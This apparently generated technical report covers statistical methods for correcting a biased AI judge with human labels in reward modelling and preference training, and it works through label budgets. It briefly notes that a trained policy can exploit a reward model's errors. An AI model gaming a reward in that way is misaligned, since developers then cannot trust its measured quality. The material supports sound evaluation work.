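estimate = (1/N)·Σ jᵢ − (1/N)·Σ (Rᵢ/ρᵢ)·(jᵢ − hᵢ).

N is the number of responses, and jᵢ and hᵢ are the judge's label and the human label for response i. The developer selects response i with probability ρᵢ, and Rᵢ is 1 if it enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. Over many draws, Rᵢ averages ρᵢ, so Rᵢ/ρᵢ averages 1 and the second term averages the judge's true mean error. This holds for any pattern of errors because it depends only on the randomness of the draw, which the developer controls.

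Suppose the developer wants more human labels where the judge errs most, and selects 100 of the 5,000 short answers (2%) and 400 of the 5,000 long ones (8%). The judge's net error is −2 in the short sample and +70 in the long one. Dividing each net error by its selection probability gives −100 and +875, for a total of 775 errors in 10,000 answers, which is again 7.75 points. A developer who ignored the probabilities would get 68/500, or 13.6 points, and estimate that only 49% of the answers are good.

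Survey statisticians developed this difference estimator decades ago to combine easily collected information about a whole population with careful measurements of a sample. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* traces prediction-powered inference to this estimator. In prediction-powered inference, a model's predictions are the easily collected information.

Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that design-based supervised learning adds a calibration step. The researcher uses the human labels to train a better predictor, then corrects its remaining error with the known selection probabilities. In the last section, calibration that ignored length gave short answers an average label of 51.7% and long ones 58.3%. The human sample would show errors of −8.3 and +8.3 points, and subtracting them would restore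 the true 60% and 50%. If the predictor is tested on the labels it was trained on, its errors will look too small. Researchers therefore use cross-fitting, in which they split the human labels into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

### Comparing the estimators

The difference estimator always gives the judge full weight. A tuned version, known as PPI++, adds a weight k:

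estimate = human average in the sample + k·(judge's average in the full set − judge's average in the sample).

The term in parentheses averages to zero over random draws, so any fixed k leaves the estimate unbiased. If k is 0, the formula doesn't use the judge's labels, and if k is 1, it gives the difference estimator. The best k depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones, and in the running example it is 0.69.

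The next table gives the standard errors for that example, with 400 human labels and enough judge labels to make their random error negligible.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.7 points |
| Difference estimator | 2.0 points |
| Tuned difference estimator | 1.8 points |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge, because it divides by J (the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which magnifies random error.

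*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of this ranking holds generally. For yes-or-no labels and a random sample, the difference estimator has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. With the best k, the tuned version reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

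Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, treating a random 10% of the votes, about 40 to 50 per pair, as the human sample. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned estimator, 35 to 44 with the plain difference estimator and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. Intervals based on the raw judge labels were narrow, but for some combinations of judge and model pair they never contained the true win rate.

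The ranking depends on random sampling. When Lee and colleagues simulated validation data with a different share of good answers, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

For grades with more than two levels, Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the average human grade at each judge grade and then correcting the remaining error. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than using a single weight k when the relationship between human and judge grades was curved.

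### A corrected anchor loss

The same subtraction works for a training loss. Let ℓ be the anchor loss for one response. For a simple random subsample, the corrected loss is

L_corr = average of ℓ(judge's label) over all responses
− average of ℓ(judge's label) over the subsample
+ average of ℓ(human label) over the subsample.

This application to anchor labels is original to this report. A developer would replace L_anc with L_corr in the joint loss. For any fixed reward model, the average of L_corr over random draws of the subsample equals the loss that would result if humans labeled every response. As the subsample grows, the values that minimize L_corr approach the human mean and deviation. The judge's systematic error then stops passing into the reward, even in the prompt-level directions that comparisons do not determine.

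The human labels should come from individual raters, as in the calibration procedure, and the judge has to label the subsample with the same prompt and model version it used for the rest. The number of human labels limits the correction's precision. A topic that makes up 2% of the responses would get about 8 of the 400 labels. If the judge errs on that topic as often as it does overall, its measured error rate there has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

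In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a loss of this form to train image generators on preferences. They show that the correction amounts to training on exaggerated labels. If people grade 4% of the responses, each correction has a weight of 25. When the judge labels a response good (1) and the human rater labels it bad (0), the training label becomes 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24.

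Over many similar responses, such extreme labels average out to a sensible share. But a network that memorizes a single response with a label of −24 can lower the loss without limit by pushing that response's predicted chance of being good toward zero. Pham and colleagues' convergence theorem rules this out by assuming bounded scores. In practice, a developer would have to cap the scores or stop training early, and check the result on held-out human labels.

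### Debiased preference training

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the correction to Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The method, DB-DPO, minimizes

average of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labeled pairs
− average of w·[ ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label) ] over the human-labeled pairs,

where ℓ is now the preference loss for one pair of answers. The weight w lets developers use external human data, whose answers may come from a different model:

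w = [ π_AI(y₁)/π_H(y₁) ] · [ π_AI(y₂)/π_H(y₂) ].

Here π_AI(y) is the probability of answer y under the model that wrote the AI-labeled pairs, and π_H(y) is its probability under the model that wrote the human-labeled pairs. If both answers in a human-labeled pair are twice as likely under π_AI as under π_H, the pair gets a weight of 4. If the same model wrote the answers in both datasets, every weight is 1. The weights correct only for differences in the answers, because the theory assumes that the prompts in both datasets come from the same distribution.

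The paper also gives an error bound for the trained policy. The part of the bound that comes from the human correction depends on the judge's rate of disagreement with people, divided by the number of human labels. Correcting a judge that agrees with people more often therefore takes fewer human labels.

The experiments used AI labels with a different planted bias for each of three tasks. For movie reviews with positive sentiment, the judge favored the first answer listed whenever two scores were close. For summaries, it favored longer ones. For dialogue, it favored answers to which its own model assigned higher probability. The target labels, which covered 20% of the data, stood in for human labels. A "gold" sentiment model supplied them for the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the summaries and dialogues. The biased judges agreed with these labels 63 to 67% of the time.

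The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a comparison text. The baseline mixes both kinds of labels without a correction. The GPT judge, gpt-6-luna, was not used in training.

| Task and grader | Mixed labels | DB-DPO | Target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, gold model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
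| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

DB-DPO consistently closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed labels and target labels. The dialogue results are the least certain, with margins of error of almost 2 points. All of the margins reflect only the choice of test prompts, not variation in training. The density-ratio weights contributed little. On summaries, setting them all to 1 lowered Haiku's win rate from 74.6% to 74.0%, a drop within the margin of error.

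A second method in the paper, DIPO, directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as the grader, but there was no improvement with GPT as the grader.

These results support using the correction to move one AI's preferences toward another's. They don't show whether it works on a reward's scale, because all the labels were comparisons.

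### Why unbiased corrections stay noisy

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that removing all of the judge's bias is often a mistake when human labels are scarce. At each training step, a model adjusts its parameters along a gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. ABC-Align mixes three estimates of it:

a·g(human labels, n items) + b·g(judge's labels, N other items) + (1 − a − b)·g(judge's labels, the same n items).

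Setting a to 1 gives the unbiased corrections, including prediction-powered inference. For any other a, the bias is (1 − a)·B, where B is the bias from using the judge's labels alone. The value of b affects only the variance.

Frankel and colleagues prove that if a is 1, the variance can't fall below S/n, where S is the part of the variation in the human gradients that the judge's gradients cannot predict. Extra judge labels don't lower this bound, because only the n human labels contain any information about that part.

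With unlimited judge labels, the value of a that minimizes the total error is

a = B² / (B² + S/n).

The same algebra applies to the share of good answers in the running example, where the raw judge's estimate is 7.75 points too high. The table shows the typical total error (root mean square) for two sample sizes.

| Human labels | Best a | Error with no bias | Error with the best a | Bias that remains |
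|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 8.21 points | 5.63 points | 4.10 points |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.84 points | 1.79 points | 0.41 points |

With 20 labels, the unbiased estimate is worse than the raw judge, and accepting some bias reduces the error by almost a third. Accepting bias makes hardly any difference with 400 labels.

The best value of a depends on B, which the developer has to estimate from the same few human labels. With 20 labels, the measured error of 7.75 points has a standard error of 8.8 points, so the judge might have no bias or three times the measured amount. ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training, and over many steps its average error approaches that of the best fixed pair. This guarantee assumes fresh data at every step, but real training on a small labeled set reuses the same labels.

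### Reward models trained with ABC-Align

Frankel and colleagues trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using Skywork's dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. In the main experiment, they simulated the judge's labels by randomly flipping a fixed share of the true preferences. With 20% flipped and true labels for 1% of the pairs, ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly. PP-SSL, an unbiased method that tunes its weight during training, reached 70%, and training on the true labels alone reached 64%.

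Randomly flipping labels doesn't favor any kind of answer, so a second experiment used real reward models as judges. Their errors clustered on features such as length and formatting. True labels were available for 5% of the pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with the true labels | True labels alone | Simple mixing | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
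| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every judge, but two results are hard to explain by better use of the judge. Adding labels from an untrained judge raised accuracy by 5 points, even though those labels carry no information about preferences. ABC-Align also did better with the judge that agreed 74% of the time than with the one that agreed 82%. Part of the gain may come from mixing in other gradients, which could keep the model from overfitting its few true labels.

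Another test separates the effect of accepting bias from the effect of tuning. Frankel and colleagues trained reward models with fixed mixtures, again with 5% true labels and 10% of the judge's labels flipped. The best biased mixture reached about 69% and the best unbiased one about 67%. With automatic tuning, ABC-Align reached 68% and PP-SSL 64%. PP-SSL would have trailed by only about 1 point with its best fixed weight, so poor tuning accounts for about 3 of the 4 points between them.

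### Removing the bias or accepting some

The case for removing all of the bias is that the result then doesn't depend on the judge's quality. A confidence interval has its stated coverage even if the judge is terrible, and more human labels bring the estimate closer to the human value. Frankel and colleagues reply that the developer should care about the total error of the reward model they train. That model contains one draw of the sampling error, and a policy can exploit that error as easily as it can exploit the judge's bias.

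For a reward's scale, though, the differences between the two kinds of error favor removing the bias. The developer can calculate the likely size of the sampling error, but the interval doesn't include the remaining judge bias. That bias also points in a known and unwelcome direction, such as toward long answers. If a developer applied an a of 0.47 to the anchor loss, about 53% of the judge's error would stay in the anchor labels, and all of that remainder would reach the reward wherever comparisons provide no information. Pairwise accuracy, the main measure in the reward-model experiments, wouldn't reveal it.

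The running example suggests that removing the bias has almost no downside for a group of responses with several hundred human labels, but that an unbiased correction can do more harm than good for a topic with 20. With so few labels, the developer should either collect more or accept that the topic's reward level is uncertain.

### Hand-picked and adaptively chosen responses

It is easy to end up with a sample that isn't random. For example, a developer who wants to catch false passes might send people only answers that the judge passed. In the running example, people reject 48 of every 251 such answers, or 19.1%. Subtracting this from the judge's pass rate gives 43.6%, far below the true 55%. Weighting the sample can't correct this estimate, because the answers that the judge wrongly failed had no chance of selection. Weighting also fails if staff choose answers that look interesting, because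 nobody knows the selection probabilities.

Developers can still choose the validation subsample adaptively if they record the selection probabilities. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies platforms that use earlier votes to decide which two models to show a user next. Its method, PP-Rank, divides each vote's contribution by the probability with which the platform chose that pair of models at the time. It also gives the judge a separate weight for each pair, which can limit the noise from rarely chosen pairs.

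The selection probabilities need a lower limit. If a pair has a 1% chance of selection, each vote on it counts 100 times as much as a vote on a pair certain to be selected. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's probability falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator can estimate its win rate at the usual speed, where the error halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Human sampling would be unnecessary only if the judge predicted every vote, and human votes are too noisy for that.

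### Shift after training

A random sample of the old policy's answers isn't a random sample of the new policy's. In an earlier example, training raised the share of long answers from 50% to 90% and lowered the share of good answers to 51%. The judge passes 66.6% of the new policy's answers, and subtracting the old average error of 7.75 points would give 58.8%, which is still above the true 51%.

Reweighting the old sample fixes this shift. Long answers get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and short ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the average error becomes 0.9 × 17.5 − 0.1 × 2, or about 15.6 points, and the estimate is 51% again. The density ratios in DB-DPO reweight whole answers in the same way. But reweighting can't correct the estimate if the new policy writes a kind of answer that the old sample doesn't contain, such as a bad answer that the judge has started to rate highly.

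Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. When Frankel and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning, they avoided the problem by scoring some of the current policy's answers at every step with the trusted reward, a program that checked answers to math problems. With human raters, a developer would more realistically draw a new random sample at intervals during training.

### Disagreement among human raters

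If the developer assigns raters at random and wants the average rater's opinion, disagreement among raters adds noise and contributes to the variance floor, but it doesn't bias the correction. Combining several opinions into a majority vote can introduce bias. If 60% of raters would call each answer in a group good, individual labels average 60% good, but the majority vote of three raters is "good" 65% of the time. With more raters per answer, the share approaches 100%. Correcting toward majority votes would raise the reward's origin for this group and hide the disagreement that a Gaussian reward model needs to measure.

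If experts label the subsample and ordinary users supply the comparisons, the correction moves the origin to the experts' standard while the ranking still reflects the users' preferences. A developer may want this, but has to decide whose opinion should count, because that can't be determined statistically.

### Correction without human labels

Egami and Shin propose using three or more imperfect labelers, such as different language models, instead of trusted labels. Their method infers each labeler's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Three labelers who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns, whose shares add up to 1, leaving seven free numbers. The seven unknowns are the true share of good answers, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two labelers would give only three free numbers for five unknowns.

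Once the error rates are known, the method converts each label into a number that is right on average:

M = (label − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

For a labeler with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, the correction turns a pass into 1.17 and a fail into −0.5. Good answers average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and bad ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. Egami and Shin combine these numbers from three labelers as M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃, which makes the result less sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated error rates.

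The method replaces human labels with several assumptions. Every labeler must do better or worse than chance, and the researcher must know that at least one does better, because otherwise "good" and "bad" could be swapped without changing the fit. The strictest assumption is that the labelers' errors are independent once the researcher accounts for the true label and the observed features of the text. These features can include length, style and embeddings (numerical representations of the text's content). The method allows labelers to share an error only if these features explain it.

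AI judges could easily violate this assumption. Suppose half of all answers are good, and three judges label everything correctly except the 20% of bad answers that sound authoritative, which all three pass. The judges then agree on every answer. If the features don't capture this tone, the method would conclude that all three judges are perfect and that 60% of the answers are good.

Egami and Shin recommend using different model families and varied prompts to make shared errors less likely. They also provide tests of the independence assumption, including one that requires more than three labelers. But no test based on the judges' labels alone could detect the error in this example, because those labels look exactly like the labels of perfect judges. A random sample of 400 answers with human labels would include about 40 that every judge passed and people rejected.

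## How many human labels bound the error

In the running example, 400 human labels corrected the judge's overall pass rate well, but a topic with 2% of the answers got only about 8 of them. The number of labels a developer needs depends on which error they want to bound: the judge's average offset, its offset within each kind of prompt or response, its error rates at the thresholds, or its error on every response that the reward model might score. A few hundred labels are enough to bound the average offset, but no number can bound the error on every response without further assumptions.

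### The average offset and the offset within groups

Suppose people and the judge both grade n randomly chosen responses from 0 to 10. The average of the differences, judge minus human, estimates the judge's average offset. If the differences have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Setting that distance equal to the largest acceptable error m and solving for n gives

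n = (1.96·σ/m)².

With σ = 1.5 points and m = 0.2 points, n is 14.7² ≈ 216.1, so the developer needs 217 labels. Halving the margin to 0.1 points raises that to 865, about four times as many.

These labels should come from 217 different responses. Suppose that 1.25 of the 2.25 variance comes from disagreement among raters, and the other 1 from real variation in the judge's error across responses. Having three people grade each response lowers the variance from disagreement to 0.42, so 137 responses are enough, but that takes 411 labels instead of 217.

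Fang and colleagues' percentile cutoffs cancel a uniform offset, so a developer who uses them needs to know how the offset differs between groups. Estimating those differences takes more labels than estimating a uniform offset.

| What the developer wants to know within 0.2 points | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Average offset | 217 |
| Offset in each of eight groups, with a 95% interval for each | 1,736 (217 per group) |
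| Offset in each of eight groups, with 95% confidence in all eight at once | 3,368 (421 per group) |
| Difference between the offsets of two groups | 866 (433 per group) |

Estimating the difference between two groups takes twice as many labels per group because both averages have sampling error. The third row is stricter than the second because there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight separate 95% intervals misses the true value. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the groups raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.73.

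The table assumes that the developer can draw labels from each group directly. A simple random sample would need 10,850 labels to include 217 from a topic that makes up 2% of the responses. Sampling small groups more heavily and recording the selection probabilities requires far fewer labels. Groups in which the judge is more erratic also need more labels. If σ is 1 for math answers and 2 for creative writing, a margin of 0.2 takes 97 labels for math and 385 for writing.

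### Sensitivity and specificity when bad responses are rare

For an error rate, the variance σ² becomes q(1 − q), where q is the sensitivity or specificity:

n = 1.96²·q(1 − q)/m².

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.9 within 5 percentage points, the developer needs 139 truly good responses. Estimating a specificity of 0.7 within the same margin takes 323 truly bad ones. Nobody knows which responses are bad until people have labeled them, so the total number of labels depends on how common bad responses are. If half of all responses are bad, the developer needs to label about 646 randomly chosen responses to find 323 bad ones. If only 5% are bad, the developer needs to label about 6,460.

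The judge is little help in finding bad answers. If the developer labels only answers that the judge fails, about 27% will be bad, but the judge's specificity will look perfect because it caught all of them. The developer also has to label answers that the judge passes, and only 1.7% of those are bad. Even with the best split between the two groups, the developer needs about 5,730 labels.

A developer may only want to confirm that false passes are rare. If the judge passes none of n truly bad responses, the 95% upper limit on its false-pass rate is roughly 3/n. A limit of 5% requires 59 bad responses, and if 5% of all responses are bad, finding that many takes about 1,180 human labels on randomly sampled responses. A limit of 1% requires 299 bad responses, or about 5,980 labels.

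The two-anchor method has two thresholds and therefore four error rates. Suppose people would call 25% of the responses bad, 50% normal and 25% good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 at both thresholds. The specificity at the lower threshold is the hardest rate to measure, because only the bad quarter of the responses can be used to estimate it. About 1,290 human labels on randomly chosen responses would be enough to estimate all four rates.

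If the aim is to correct the share of good responses, measuring error rates can be a wasteful use of labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate. With unlimited judge labels, it is

[ (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where θ is the true share of good responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly bad and truly good responses with human labels. With θ at 0.5 and the same error rates as before, a margin of 5 points takes 641 labels split equally between good and bad responses, or 614 with the best split. Human labels alone would take 385.

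Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can have a lower variance than the same number of human labels used without the judge. At the error rates they measured, none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test. Error rates are still worth measuring if the developer plans to reuse them on data with a different share of good responses.

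### The error on every response

Training pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, so a developer might want to bound the judge's error on every response. No finite sample can do this by itself. A judge that matches human labels on all of 1,000 random responses could still score 0.1% of responses 10 points too high, because a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing none of them. That error adds only 0.01 points to the average in the original data, but it could add more after training if the policy produces those responses more often. However large the sample, some kind of response could be so rare that the sample probably misses it, and the judge's error on it could be as large as the scale allows.

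Ludwig and colleagues prove that even a small limit on the error in every score only bounds the bias in a later estimate and doesn't remove it, because the errors can correlate with the variable under study. A judge that is never off by more than 0.2 points could still score every long answer 0.2 too high and every short one 0.2 too low, which would create a false gap of 0.4 points between long and short answers.

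A developer can keep the number of labels finite by limiting the groups to check. With 1,000 groups and the earlier margin of 0.2 points, the developer needs 926 labels per group for 95% confidence in all of them at once. If the groups overlap, one label can count toward many of them. Labeling about 18,500 randomly chosen responses would be enough if every group contained at least 5% of the responses. Without overlap, the total would be 926,000 labels. The number needed per group rises slowly as groups are added, from 217 for one group to 421 for eight and 926 for a thousand, so the size of the smallest group usually matters more than the number of groups.

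The developer can instead assume that the judge's error changes smoothly. Suppose it changes by at most 1 point over the whole range of any feature, such as length. The developer can divide the responses into cells small enough that the error varies by at most 0.2 points within each one, then measure each cell's average error to within 0.2 points. The resulting estimate of the judge's error is off by at most 0.4 points for any response. One feature takes 5 cells and 1,085 labels, two take 100 cells and 21,700 labels, and three take 3,375 cells and about 732,000 labels. Making the bound hold for all cells at once would take more labels. A reward model uses thousands of features, so the developer can't get this kind of guarantee unless only a few of them affect the judge's error.

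Theorems about learned functions replace the number of features with a measure of the model's complexity. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* bounds the reward that DB-DPO loses. The human-label term in this bound is proportional to (vν/n)^(1/4), where v is the complexity, ν is the judge's rate of disagreement with people and n is the number of human labels. Halving this term takes 16 times as many labels, or 4 times as many under stronger conditions that raise the exponent to 1/2. The constants are unknown, so a developer can't use the theorem to calculate how many labels to buy. The theorem also bounds the average loss over prompts, not the loss on the worst one.

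### What the judge's labels save

The judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an average human grade. If the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones is r, the judge's labels explain a share r² of the variance in human grades. With abundant judge labels, only the unexplained part still depends on the human sample, so the variance of the tuned difference estimator is

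σ_h²·(1 − r²)/n,

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the human grades. Without the judge, the same precision would take n/(1 − r²) human labels, which is called the effective sample size.

| Correlation r | What 100 human labels are worth | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 526 | 81% |

The figure of 217 labels already includes most of this saving, because it relies on differences between the judge and people. Suppose human and judge grades both have a standard deviation of 2 points and their correlation is about 0.72. Their differences then have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Estimating the average human grade within 0.2 points takes 385 human labels without the judge, 217 with the difference estimator and 186 with the tuned version. Ludwig and colleagues show that, with abundant judge labels, the difference estimator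 beats human labels alone if the judge's errors vary less than the human grades. When human and judge grades have equal standard deviations, this means a correlation above 0.5.

Disagreement among raters limits how many human labels even a perfect judge can save. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's lower estimate of the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rating is 0.48. A judge that gave every response its consensus grade would therefore have an r² of only 0.48 with such ratings, and each human label would be worth at most 1.9 labels used without the judge. Averaging three raters raises the reliability to 0.73 and the limit to 3.7 per response, but each response then needs three labels.

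The relevant correlation is also the one within the group of answers whose level the developer wants to estimate. A judge and human raters may both grade math answers higher than chat answers, which raises the overall correlation. If r is 0.7 overall but 0.4 within each topic, a human label is worth 1.2 for estimating a topic's level.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, under certain conditions, a judge can at most double the effective sample size, from n to 2n. The labels must be yes-or-no, the human sample must be random and the estimate must be unbiased. The judge must also agree with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The limit holds because r² is then at most 0.5, and no unbiased method that uses only these labels can exceed it.

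A judge that passes every answer illustrates the last condition. If 90% of a model's answers are good, this judge agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. The theorem covers judges that agree with people no more often than that. If another judge also reaches 90% agreement but errs only by failing good answers, its r² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8. If half of its errors are false passes instead, its r² is 0.20 and each label is worth 1.25.

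High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge saves human labels or that its average offset is small. At 90% agreement, a judge's pass rate can be 10 points too high or too low if all its errors go the same way. If people pass 90% of the answers, a judge that passes a random 90% agrees with them 82% of the time and has no average offset, but its verdicts have zero correlation with theirs, so it saves no labels.

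Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no labels, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the gains, which slightly exceeded a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B. These models are old, but the theorem's limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it also applies when newer judges grade equally new models.

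The limit rises to a factor of four if the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. The theorem also may not apply when judging is much easier than answering, or when few of the responses in a group are good. It doesn't apply in the running example, where the judge agrees with people on 84% of answers and only 55% are good. Even so, the correlation is only 0.68, which makes the 400 human labels worth about 735.

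### Dividing a budget between people and the judge

Judge labels are cheap but not free. In 1970 the statistician Aaron Tenenbein described double sampling, in which a cheap, fallible method classifies a large sample and an expensive, accurate one classifies a part of it. Let M be the number of responses the judge labels, including the n that people also label. The variance of the tuned estimate is

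σ_h²·[ (1 − r²)/n + r²/M ].

If a human label costs c_h and a judge label costs c_j, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to choose

M/n = √[ r²/(1 − r²) · c_h/c_j ].

With r = 0.7, human labels at $1 and judge labels at 1 cent, this ratio is 9.8. In the example with a standard deviation of 2 points and a margin of 0.2, the developer would buy 216 human labels and about 2,120 judge labels for $237, instead of 385 human labels for $385. Below a correlation of about 0.2, judge labels are not worth buying for this purpose, even at 1 cent each.

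A developer who trains a reward model usually has far more judge labels than this formula gives, because training requires them as anchors. The developer has already paid for those labels and only has to decide how many human labels to add.

### Measured label budgets

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* tested the DB-DPO correction and the related method DIPO on a fixed set of 14,764 summarization prompts, varying the share that had trusted target labels from Claude Haiku. The table shows how often the trained models' summaries beat the reference summaries.

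| Method and grader | 5% (738) | 10% (1,476) | 20% (2,953) | 30% (4,429) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB-DPO, Haiku | 69.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 76.3% |
| DB-DPO, GPT | 69.9% | 72.5% | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| DIPO, Haiku | 69.0% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 68.2% |
| DIPO, GPT | 68.2% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 63.5% |

DB-DPO improved with each increase in labels, but with diminishing returns. With Haiku as the grader, going from 5% to 10% labels added 3.9 points and took 738 more labels, while going from 10% to 30% added 2.9 points and took four times as many additional labels. Training with target labels throughout gave 81.6%, and DB-DPO's gap to that result fell from 12.1 to 5.3 points as the number of labels increased sixfold. If the gap shrank with the inverse square root of the number of labels, it would have fallen to 4.9 points. The result is therefore closer to this rate than to the slower of the two theoretical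 rates, though four data points are weak evidence.

DIPO's win rate, as graded by GPT, fell by 4.7 points when the share of human labels rose from 5% to 30%, while the uncorrected baseline's rose from 67.3% to 68.8%. The drop is larger than the margins of error of about 1.2 points, but those margins leave out variation between training runs. The drop may also come partly from how DIPO is trained. Its formula is unbiased on paper, but the method clips its importance weights to limit noise, which can introduce a bias that extra labels don't remove.

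Survey research provides a clearer case where labels stop helping. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studied "digital twins", language models that predict how a particular person would answer. In one test, six models predicted how much American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. The researchers measured the prediction error on people who had taken the original survey, then used that error to correct predictions for a different group. The original human results ranged from 24 to 38 points, and the table shows how far the corrected results were from them.

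| Model | No correction | 25 labels | 100 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.5 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5 | 18.2 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.9 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 29.5 |

For GPT-5.4, the deviation roughly halved when the labels quadrupled, as expected of sampling error. For Llama 4 Scout, it barely fell after 25 labels. This follows from the formula for the correction. With unlimited labels, the remaining deviation equals the difference between the model's predictions for the two groups of people. For Llama 4 Scout, that difference was about 29 points, and more labels from the first group can't reduce it. The second group never took the survey, so nobody knows how much of the difference is error. A developer who corrects a judge with labels from an external dataset takes the same risk.

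Wang and colleagues also found that the savings were small. In 12 behavioral experiments, the median within-condition correlation between the twins' predictions and people's answers was 0.03, and the highest was 0.26. Replacing a share s of the human labels requires a correlation of at least √s, so replacing 10% requires 0.32. In the survey test, the best model could have lowered the variance by 6.9% if the ideal weight for its predictions had been known. When the researchers estimated that weight from the available labels, the variance often rose.

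Some guidelines set the human sample as a share of the data. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, advise having experts label "typically 5–10% of the corpus". But precision depends mainly on the number of labels, not the share. With σ at 1.5 points, labelling 5% of 1,000 texts gives 50 labels and a margin of about 0.4 points, while labelling 5% of 50,000 responses gives 2,500 labels and a margin of about 0.06. The rule can therefore give too few labels for a small dataset and more than needed to estimate the average of a large one, although 2,500 labels may still be too few for its rarest topics.

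### Choosing a sample size

The following procedure combines these results.

1. Decide how the reward will be used and how large an error would change the decision. Differences in offset between prompts matter for filtering answers across prompts, for example, but not for picking the best answer to each.
2. List the groups whose levels matter before looking at any human labels. Keep the list short, and merge groups that are too small to sample.
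3. Collect a random pilot sample of about 30 labels per group, and estimate the standard deviation of the judge's errors in each. With 30 labels, the estimate is rough enough that the true requirement could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8 times the calculated one. For error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of 10 truly good and 10 truly bad responses.
4. Calculate the number of labels for each target, allowing for the number of groups, and use the largest.
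5. Be cautious about counting on savings from the tuned estimator. A correlation of 0.72 in a pilot of 30 is compatible with true values from 0.49 to 0.86, so a human label could be worth 1.3 or 3.8.
6. Draw the full sample at random within each group from the responses that the judge labeled, and record the selection probabilities.
7. Keep some human labels out of training, and use them to check the finished reward model's level in each group.
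8. Repeat the check on new responses when the policy or the judge changes.

For eight groups with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 95% confidence that all eight bounds hold, the developer needs 544 labels in total for a margin of 0.5 points, 1,496 for 0.3, 3,368 for 0.2 and 13,464 for 0.1. At $1 per label, $1,500 is enough to bound each group's offset within 0.3 points. A developer who needs a tighter bound for the same money has to measure fewer groups.
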